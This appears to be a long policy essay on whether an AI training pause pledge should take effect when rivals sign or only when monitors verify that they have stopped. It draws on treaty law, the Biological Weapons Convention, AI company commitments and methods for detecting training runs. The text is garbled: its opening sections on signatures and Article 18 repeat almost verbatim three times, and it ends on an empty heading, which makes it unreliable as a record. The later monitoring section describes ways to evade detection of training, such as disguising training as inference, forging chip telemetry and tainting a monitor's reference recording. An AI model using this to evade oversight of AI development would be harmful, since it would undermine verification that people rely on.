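# Conditioning an AI pause pledge on rivals' signatures or on their verified compliance

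## What a rival's signature shows

A company or state can promise to pause AI training if its rivals do the same, but it must say whether their signatures are enough or whether it needs evidence that they have stopped. A pledge that takes effect "once our rivals have signed" needs to define signing, because people use the word for at least six different acts, some of which create no obligation. The table lists these acts in rough order of legal weight, as they would apply to a promise to pause training of the most capable ("frontier") AI models.

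| Act | Who performs it | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A chief executive or head of government | Nothing in itself, though a false statement can cause trouble under consumer-protection or securities law |
| Signed company commitment | A company, alone or with others | Usually nothing that a court would enforce; the company can rewrite or withdraw it |
| Signature of a treaty | A state | In most arms control treaties, only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose |
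| Ratification | A state, after whatever approval its constitution demands | To carry out the treaty once it is in force |
| Entry into force | Nobody in particular: it follows when enough states have ratified | Full performance by every state that has ratified |
| Domestic law | A legislature or regulator | Companies and individuals must comply or face penalties |

An exchange in September 2026 is an example of the top row. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed. Altman's reply set no limit on OpenAI's training, and Amodei had not asked for a halt. A loosely worded trigger, such as "public agreement among leading developers that AI must slow down", would arguably have been met that week.

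### Treaty signature and Article 18

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets negotiators choose whether a treaty binds a state on signature, under Article 12, or only on ratification, under Article 14 (FCDO, 1980). Arms control treaties almost always require ratification, so states tend to sign them well before they are bound. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which can reject a text the president has already signed, as it did with the nuclear test ban of 1996.

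Even before a treaty binds a state, Article 18 can oblige it to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty" (quoted in Kritsiotis, *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*). A state that has signed subject to ratification owes this duty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has already consented to be bound owes it until the treaty enters into force, provided this is not unduly delayed.

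On a common narrow reading, an act defeats a treaty's purpose only if it makes later performance impossible or pointless. This has an awkward result for treaties that set general rules of conduct. A state that signs a landmine ban and keeps laying mines can still stop on the day the ban takes effect, so on this reading it has not defeated the treaty's purpose, even if the mines kill or injure people in the meantime.

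A training pause has the same problem with an added complication. A signatory that keeps training during the interim can also stop on the appointed day, but by then it has a stronger model. The extra training arguably defeats the treaty's purpose if that purpose is to keep everyone below some level of capability, but probably doesn't if it is only to halt training from a given date. Anyone who cares about the interim should write a freeze into the treaty rather than rely on Article 18.

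A signatory can also leave easily. In May 2002 the United States ended whatever interim duty it had under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000, by writing to the United Nations that it did not intend to join. (The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.) Article 18 binds states, and a treaty normally reaches a company through domestic law, so a pledge that names both China and OpenAI has to specify a different act for each.

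### The case for pausing on signatures

A signature trigger turns the pledge into a duty to pause as soon as the named rivals have formally committed themselves. This has advantages, even though most such commitments require little of those who make them.

A rival's signature is public, and anyone can check it in minutes. Nobody has to argue over what a satellite image shows or let a foreign inspector into a data centre that a government regards as secret.

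A joint signature can also prevent a deadlock. If every developer insists on seeing the others stop first, none will stop, even if all of them would be glad to. A joint signature with a common start date lets them all commit at once. Companies may need a government's help here, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can face problems under competition law. Amodei acknowledged this in September, when he described some forms of coordination as legally challenging.

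Signing also makes it politically harder for a government to break the pause. Its opponents and allies can hold it to the pledge, and an employee who learns of a secret training run can point to a broken promise. This effect will vary a lot between countries. It is presumably weakest where the press is weakest, which is also where secret training would be easiest to hide.

I find the institutional argument the strongest of these.

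## What a rival's signature shows

A pledge that takes effect "once our rivals have signed" must define "signed", because people use the word for at least six different acts, some of which create no obligation. The table lists these acts in rough order of legal weight, as they would apply to a promise to pause the training of frontier (the most capable) AI models.

| Act | Who performs it | What it obliges them to do |
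|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A chief executive or head of government | Nothing in itself, though a false statement can cause trouble under consumer-protection or securities law |
| Signed company commitment | A company, alone or with others | Usually nothing that a court would enforce; the company can rewrite or withdraw it |
| Signature of a treaty | A state | In most arms control treaties, only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose |
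| Ratification | A state, after whatever approval its constitution demands | To carry out the treaty once it is in force |
| Entry into force | Nobody in particular: it usually follows when enough states have ratified | Full performance by every state that has ratified |
| Domestic law | A legislature or regulator | Companies and individuals must comply or face penalties |

An exchange in September 2026 is an example of the top row. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to pace frontier AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman's reply set no limit on OpenAI's training, and Amodei had not asked for a halt. A loosely worded trigger, such as "public agreement among leading developers that AI must slow down", would arguably have fired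 that week.

### Treaty signature and Article 18

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, negotiators can choose whether a treaty binds states when they sign it (Article 12) or only when they ratify it (Article 14; FCDO 1980). Arms control treaties almost always require ratification, so states tend to sign them well before they are bound. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which can reject a treaty the president has signed, as it did with the 1996 nuclear test ban.

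Article 18 partly fills the gap by requiring a state to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty" (quoted in Kritsiotis, *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*). A state that has signed subject to ratification owes this duty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has consented to be bound owes it until the treaty enters into force, provided entry into force is not unduly delayed.

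On a common narrow reading, an act defeats a treaty's purpose only if it makes later performance impossible or pointless. This reading forbids little when a treaty sets general rules of conduct. A state that signs a landmine ban and keeps laying mines can still stop on the day the ban takes effect, so it has not defeated the ban's purpose, whatever harm the mines do in the meantime.

A training pause has the same problem. A signatory can also train through the interim and stop on the appointed day, but it will then have a stronger model. The extra training run arguably defeats the treaty's purpose if that purpose is to keep everyone below some level of capability, but probably doesn't if the purpose is only to halt training from a given date. Anyone who cares about the interim should write a freeze into the text rather than rely on Article 18.

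A signatory can also leave easily. In May 2002 the United States told the United Nations that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court, whose statute it had signed in 2000, and that it therefore had no legal obligations arising from its signature. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention either, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 18 of that convention binds states, while a treaty normally reaches a company through domestic law, so a pledge that names both China and OpenAI has to specify a different act for each.

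### The case for pausing on signatures

Under a signature trigger, the pledge becomes a duty to pause as soon as the named rivals have formally committed themselves. Such a trigger has advantages, even though most of these formal commitments oblige rivals to do little.

A rival's signature is public, and anybody can check it in minutes. Checking it doesn't require governments to agree on what a satellite image shows or to let foreign inspectors into data centres they regard as secret.

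Conditioning the pledge on rivals' signatures also avoids a deadlock. If every developer insists on seeing the others stop first, nobody stops, even if all of them would be glad to. A joint signature with a common start date lets them commit at the same time. Companies may need a government's help to do this, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can face problems under competition law. Amodei described some forms of coordination as legally challenging for companies acting alone.

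Signing also makes it politically harder for a government to carry on with AI development. Its opponents and allies can hold it to the pledge, and an employee who learns of a secret training run can point to a broken promise. This effect will vary a lot between countries and is presumably weakest where the press is weakest, which is also where secret training would be easier to hide.

Perhaps the best argument for accepting a signature is that verification depends on institutions that agreements create. Inspectors need legal authority, a budget and rights of access, so demanding working verification before anybody signs can mean demanding something that only a signature will produce. In a small recent example, Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with the access of an employee who check whether a company follows its stated safety practices.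 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with them by November. That is the company's own account, and a company gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by stopping training. Still, a public commitment did lead to some monitoring within about two months.

A refusal to sign is also informative, because a rival that won't sign a pause pledge is unlikely to be planning a pause. A signature therefore makes sense as a necessary condition, whatever else a pledge requires.

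A signature distinguishes honest rivals from dishonest ones only if the dishonest ones are less willing to sign. A pledge that takes effect when rivals sign gives the dishonest ones a stronger incentive to do so. If my signature makes my competitors stop, and nobody can check what I do afterwards, I have more reason to sign if I intend to cheat than if I intend to comply.

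## What a rival's signature shows

A pledge that takes effect "once our rivals have signed" needs a definition of signing. People use the word for at least six acts, some of which create no obligation. The table lists them in rough order of legal weight, as they would apply to a promise to pause training of the most capable ("frontier") AI models.

| Act | Who performs it | What it obliges them to do |
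|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A chief executive or head of government | Nothing in itself, though a false statement can cause trouble under consumer-protection or securities law |
| Signed company commitment | A company, alone or with others | Usually nothing that a court would enforce; the company can rewrite or withdraw it |
| Signature of a treaty | A state | In most arms control treaties, only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose |
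| Ratification | A state, after whatever approval its constitution demands | To carry out the treaty once it is in force |
| Entry into force | Nobody in particular: it usually follows when enough states have ratified | Full performance by every state that has ratified |
| Domestic law | A legislature or regulator | Companies and individuals must comply or face penalties |

An example of the top row occurred in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to pace frontier AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei was not asking for a halt, and Altman's reply set no limit on OpenAI's training. A pledge with a loosely worded trigger, such as "public agreement among leading developers that AI must slow down", would arguably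 have taken effect that week.

### Treaty signature and Article 18

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the rules for states. It lets negotiators choose whether a state consents to be bound by signature (Article 12) or by ratification (Article 14) (FCDO 1980, the British government's official print). Arms control treaties almost always require ratification, so signing tends to come well before the obligation. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and a president can sign a text that the Senate then rejects, as happened with the 1996 nuclear test ban.

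Article 18 fills part of the gap by requiring a state to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty", as quoted in Kritsiotis's *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*. A state that has signed subject to ratification has this duty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has already consented to be bound has the duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that this is not unduly delayed.

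On a common narrow reading, an act defeats a treaty's purpose only if it makes later performance impossible or pointless. This reading works awkwardly for treaties that set general rules of conduct. A state that signed a landmine ban and kept laying mines would not have defeated the ban's purpose, because it could still stop on the day the ban took effect, even if the mines killed people before then.

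A training pause has the same problem, except that a signatory that trains through the interim can stop on the appointed day with a stronger model. The extra training has arguably defeated the treaty's purpose if that purpose is to keep everyone below some level of capability, but probably not if it is only to halt training from a given date. Anyone who cares about the interim would do better to write a freeze into the text than to rely on Article 18.

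A state can also easily end the obligations created by its signature. The United States signed the statute of the International Criminal Court in 2000, but in May 2002 it told the United Nations that it did not intend to join and had no legal obligations arising from its signature. (The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.) Article 18 also binds only states. A treaty normally applies to a company through domestic law, so a pledge that names both China and OpenAI has to specify a different act for each.

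### The case for pausing on signatures

A signature trigger turns the pledge into a duty to pause as soon as the named rivals have formally committed themselves. It has real advantages, even though most of these formal commitments require little of anyone.

A rival's signature is public, and anybody can check it in minutes. Checking it doesn't require governments to agree on what a satellite image shows or to let foreign inspectors into data centres they regard as secret.

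A joint signature with a common start date also avoids a deadlock by letting developers commit at the same time. If each insisted on seeing the others stop first, none would stop, even if all of them would be glad to. Companies may need a government's help to coordinate this way, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law. Amodei described some forms of coordination as legally challenging without government support.

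Signing also makes it politically harder for a government to continue development. Its opponents and allies can hold it to the pledge, and an employee who learns of a secret training run can point to a broken promise. How much this matters will vary a lot between countries. It presumably matters least where the press is weakest, which is also where secret training would be easier to hide.

Perhaps the best argument for conditioning a pledge on signatures is that inspectors need legal authority, a budget and rights of access, which come from agreements. Requiring working verification before anybody signs can therefore mean requiring something that only a signature will produce. In a small recent example, Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check whether a company follows its stated safety practices. *We Must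 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with them by November. This is the company's own account, and admitting evaluators is a much smaller step than stopping training, but a public commitment did lead to some monitoring within about two months.

A refusal to sign is also informative, because a rival that won't sign is unlikely to be planning a pause. It therefore makes sense to treat a signature as a necessary condition, whatever else a pledge requires.

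Whether a rival's signature is sufficient evidence that it will pause depends on who else would sign. A signature distinguishes honest rivals from dishonest ones only if the dishonest ones are less willing to sign, and conditioning the pledge on signatures makes them more willing. If a developer's signature makes its competitors stop, and nobody can check what it does afterwards, a developer that intends to cheat has a strong reason to sign promptly.

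### The Biological Weapons Convention

The best-documented case of a great power signing a ban and then doing the opposite is the Biological Weapons Convention.

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without waiting for any other country's signature, and confined American research to defence. The weapons added little to the arsenal of a country that already had nuclear ones, and a ban might keep poorer states from getting them. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years.

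The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Article I bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with the means to deliver them. Article II gave parties nine months from entry into force to destroy what they had. The Convention provided for no inspectors or routine declarations. A state that suspected another could consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed on the first day, ratified, and served with the United States and Britain as one of the three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty and collect the ratifications.

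By then the Soviet leadership had begun to expand its weapons programme. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that hid military work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

The first strong public clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a closed city in the Urals with a military microbiology facility. Reports reached the West through émigrés, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some serious Western scientists found this plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Nixon to give up biological weapons. Meselson's team could not work in the city until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 the team reported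 that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the facility on a single day.

Proof of the wider programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989, seventeen and a half years after the signature. British and American officials confronted Moscow in private and visited several sites in January 1991, where their hosts still denied everything. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

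American intelligence suspected particular sites by the mid-1970s, but the suspicions were hard to confirm. A plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, the Convention permitted defensive research, and nobody had a right to inspect the sites. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, despite their signature and their renunciation, until a tour of American sites in December 1991 changed his mind.

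Most parties to the Convention appear to have kept it, so the case does not show that signatures are worthless, though most of those parties never had a programme to give up. A count of signatories can look reassuring even when the one or two capable rivals are in breach. A signature trigger also risks starting a pause when a rival has signed but keeps going. The American decision was not an example of this, because Washington had given up the weapons for its own reasons, and it still had its nuclear deterrent. A developer that stopped frontier training because a rival had signed would have no such fallback, and a lag of even one year might be too long.

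Iraq adds a footnote on Article 18. It signed the Convention in 1972, did not ratify until 1991, and built biological weapons in between.

### What AI companies did after signing

AI companies' records are more recent and much less dramatic. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report publicly on risks. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

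In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately. They initially agreed on 75.6% of the items, and the group settled the rest by discussion. Much of the initial disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, which did not always make clear, even to careful readers, what a signatory had promised.

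The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The variation between promises is more useful than the average. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also happens to be good marketing. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, got credit for sharing information with the government. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% and 22.9%. The scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

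A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance, which is weaker than a finding of breach. The companies had mostly not promised to publish proof, and some have decent reasons to keep quiet about security. So the study doesn't show how often companies broke their word, but it does show that outsiders often could not tell whether they had, a year or more after most of them signed.

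The scores offer some support to defenders of signature triggers. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the September group. More time to publish may explain part of the gap, but both groups had at least 15 months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, an early signature is better evidence of what kind of company signed than of whether signing changes what a company does.

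The commitments that companies made around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 come closer to a pause. Twenty companies signed, including three from China. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risk below them, in the wording quoted by *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They also agreed to publish safety frameworks containing those thresholds by February 2025, a promise that should have been easy to keep. By November 2025, according to the same paper, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one.

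In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 published company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for good risk management. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores rate the documents, not the companies' conduct, and the criteria draw on industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power. More important for a pledge, they found that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept them. The number of frameworks does not seem to have grown since. Williams and Freund also count twelve companies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary updated in March 2026.

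### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic promised something like a pause and later took the promise back. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outrun the safeguards.

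The promise always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through its successive versions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor on course for imminent catastrophe. The second allowed it whenever another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

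Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. The stated reason is a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Williams and Freund add that a company that must pause on reaching a threshold has a motive not to notice that it has reached it. They were uneasy about the change but concluded that candour is better than a promise nobody would keep. Others were harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regarded the commitment as broken, and that some now gave no weight to any laboratory's safety promises.

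Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a conditional pledge. It now promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that it holds a significant lead. It also promises to do so if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case it must at least match them. A competitor's signature triggers neither duty. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

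For someone drafting a signature trigger, this episode is less alarming than the Soviet one because Anthropic withdrew openly, in a dated, published document. A pledge can be written to lapse when a named rival withdraws, but it has no comparable safeguard against a rival that leaves its signature in place and trains in secret.

Nine months later Anthropic did delay a training run, although no commitment required it to. (An April revision of its policy had stated that it remained free to pause (Anthropic, 2026).) On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company was putting off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic's formal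 commitments would therefore have been a poor guide to its conduct, since within a single year it dropped a promise to pause and then partly paused without one.

### The White House accord

The most recent signatures came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six technology companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times noted in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

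Under the one-page text, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. The text does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both honour it and produce audits that are not comparable.

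None of the accord's four measures limits training, so it could not serve as the trigger for a pause. It does show how quickly leading American developers will sign when a president asks them to. A pledge that covered only the accord's signatories would leave out Microsoft and every Chinese developer. The accord's provision for outside evaluators is the part worth building on, since a later agreement could give them a common method and something specific to check.

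### Why these records do not give odds for a pause

Neither the 53% average nor the count of twelve frameworks from twenty signatories measures the chance that a rival would honour a signed pause.

The promises required little sacrifice. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, and rewarding people who report security flaws costs a little money. In a long pause, a company could lose its position in the market, and a state might see its security at stake. The temptation to cheat would be far larger, which suggests that the existing records give too optimistic a picture of how well a pause pledge would be kept. Even Anthropic's delay is weak evidence about a long pause. Nolan reported that its shares rose by roughly 7% on the news, and investors probably wouldn't welcome an open-ended halt.

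Companies may be more likely to keep a pause pledge than their low scores on the 2023 commitments suggest. Many of those scores reflect vague wording and a lack of published evidence, and a well-drafted pause could be much more precise than a promise to "advance privacy". A company that broke a joint pause would also give its rivals a reason to restart, which might deter it if it expected them to find out. The 2023 commitments had no such deterrent, because no company's restraint depended on them. A pause would also attract far more scrutiny from governments and the press than a missing policy document does.

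Weighing these effects takes judgement, and the probability of compliance that would justify pausing needs a separate estimate. A specific rival's record is still useful for narrower purposes. A company that did not publish a framework it had promised, when publishing would have revealed no secrets and cost little, deserves less credit for signing a pause than a company that did publish. If none of a rival's past promises came with a way to check them, its record of keeping them mostly reflects what it chose to publish.

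## What monitors can observe of a rival's AI training

A compliance trigger makes a pledge binding only when agreed evidence shows that the named rivals have stopped training, so the evidence must not depend on what those rivals choose to publish. The amount of such evidence outsiders can get varies widely. A large data centre is visible in satellite images, but eight chips in a back room are not, even though they are enough for a good deal of AI research.

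Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, start from declarations. Each party confidentially reports its large computing clusters and what it uses them for, and monitors then check four claims:

- the clusters did the work that the party declared;
- that work complied with the rules;
- the clusters did no other work on a large scale;
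- the party has no large clusters that it left out.

A rival that cheats needs to get past only one of these checks and will presumably pick the weakest. If monitors would catch 95% of secret training runs in declared clusters but only 30% of those in hidden ones, the rival's chance of being caught is about 30%, and better meters in the declared clusters won't raise it.

Baker and colleagues group the available tools into six layers. Any one layer, if fully built, could be enough on its own for all four checks.

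| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep signed records of the work they do | Chip security has a mixed record, and monitors may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Separate devices log a sample of the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, which monitors compare with the declared work | The readings are imprecise |
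| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations, with protection and perhaps rewards | Violators can pick loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Monitors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance this way. In July 2025, though, they thought cheats could probably get around the first three layers until researchers made substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but their reliability is unclear. These conclusions apply to work on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for months.

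Two reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) overlap with this one. MIRI is a Californian non-profit whose researchers have drafted a treaty to halt frontier AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to locate chips and check what they are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers the harder problem of verifying a ban on research.

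### Large data centres and their power use

Analysts can search satellite or aerial photographs for large new buildings with heavy electrical and cooling equipment. Infrared images can show the heat of a working data centre, and grid records, where analysts can get them, show how much electricity it uses. The power supply limits how many chips a site can run and therefore how much computation it can do, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes using energy data to estimate both. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 150-megawatt site can run at most about 100,000 chips.

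A country can photograph a rival's sites by satellite without asking permission. American and Soviet (later Russian) arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and similar means, and banned interference with them. A pause treaty could copy that clause. The pictures reveal little beyond a site's location and size, and the two superpowers were willing to tell each other where their nuclear bases were.

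However, a photograph doesn't show what the chips are doing. Training uses a lot of power for long stretches, but so can running a popular chatbot. Smaller training runs would be too small to notice in a large site's power use. BLOOM, an openly available language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is a thousandth of the 150-megawatt site's capacity.

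A state can also put a data centre underground, under the sea or inside what looks like a factory. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers. Hiding a data centre is risky, since few companies know how to build one underwater and any contractor could reveal it. If the rival cooperates, inspectors can check a building's design during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does to make sure that nuclear plants have no hidden rooms or pipes.

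For a promise not to build large new clusters, photographs are still decent evidence, and they need no new technology.

### The number and location of advanced chips

Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so a register of chips could cover most of the world's supply from a few starting points. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on the chips rather than hoping to spot secret data centres. A register might work like this:

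1. The factory gives each chip an identity that is hard to fake and enters it in the register.
2. Every owner reports sales and moves, until the chip is destroyed.
3. Inspectors visit data centres and check that a random sample of chips is where the register puts them.
4. Tamper-evident cameras record any removals between visits.

Random sampling is good at detecting large diversions of chips. If a rival has secretly moved 5% of its registered chips, a random check of 100 has a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. The chance falls to 63% if the rival has moved 1%, and to below 10% if it has moved 0.1%.

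Inspections require the rival's government to let inspectors into data centres, but not to show them any software. Scher and Thiergart thought that inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a global register, identity checks on buyers of computing power, and chips designed not to exceed a set amount of computation. They concede that some of these measures, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready to use.

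A chip could also prove its location remotely by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres from the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracts the key can have a different machine reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart expected that chips would need better protection against tampering before monitors could rely on this method.

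The main gap is the chips that companies sold before anyone kept a register. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Inspectors could perhaps trace many of them, but smuggled chips are unlikely to appear in anybody's sales records. Monitoring is easier when fewer countries hold large numbers of chips, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart see export controls as helpful to verification.

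### Whether a declared cluster is training or serving users

A pause on training would presumably let companies keep running their existing models for users, which engineers call inference. The same chips can do both training and inference, so counting chips doesn't show whether a rival has paused. Most of the new experimental work in 2026 was on this problem.

During the training of a large model, thousands of chips calculate together, slow down to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Answering users' requests doesn't produce this pattern, because the requests arrive at irregular times.

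In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to detect this rhythm with a single meter on a data centre's power supply. The tempo of a real training run drifts, for instance when chips overheat, so their software tracks gradual changes in it. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of the training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a main training run.

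They also tested eight ways of hiding training. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. At its best, this hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, this method also took 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result, and a cheat who used it might need a similar increase.

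These results come from simulated power data. The software detects a regular rhythm whatever its cause, so other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger it. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm completely. The meter also has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

A probe around the power cable of a single chip gives much finer detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip, while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

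They then disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed training by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth, which mixes inference with brief updates to a small part of the model, only 48% to 88% of the time. A rule written for that disguise raised detection to at least 98%. This is encouraging, but they wrote the rule after seeing the disguise, and a real cheat would look for a disguise that nobody had seen.

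Chips can also report their own power use and temperature through built-in software. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports about 98% accuracy in detecting training from such readings, falling to 43% when the training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. The larger problem is that the operator controls the software and could forge the readings or replay old ones. An external probe avoids this, but somebody has to install it in the rival's data centre and make sure nobody tampers with it.

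All these classifiers learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work on one H200 GPU, so that it would flag anything different. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

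The monitor's weak point is its reference recording, because the operator controls the chip while the monitor records. In one test, slipping 90 seconds of training into less than half an hour of reference data kept the monitor from detecting the best-hidden training run, and no alarm showed that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles a well-disguised run. An alarm also proves only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an innocent mistake.

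These figures come from a single chip running a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by frontier standards, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. They therefore do not show how a finished system would perform. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,000 an hour in a cluster of 10,000 chips. Perhaps monitors could ignore alarms unless they go off on many chips at once, as they should in a large training run, but this would have to be tested on a real cluster.

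Scher and Thiergart suggest the cruder method of restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, say, would keep its fast internal links but have only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text for users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in a big training run. Monitors would need physical access but no view of the code, and the equipment would need only minor changes. A rival could still train whatever fits on 128 chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all traffic on the link to the outside, which would give monitors raw evidence to compare with the declared work.

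Closer measurement exposes more secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used power and electromagnetic signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and other work that reconstructed users' text from activity inside a model. A government could reasonably suspect a rival of using a probe to spy, but it would probably object much less to a meter on the building's power supply.

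### How much computation a training run used

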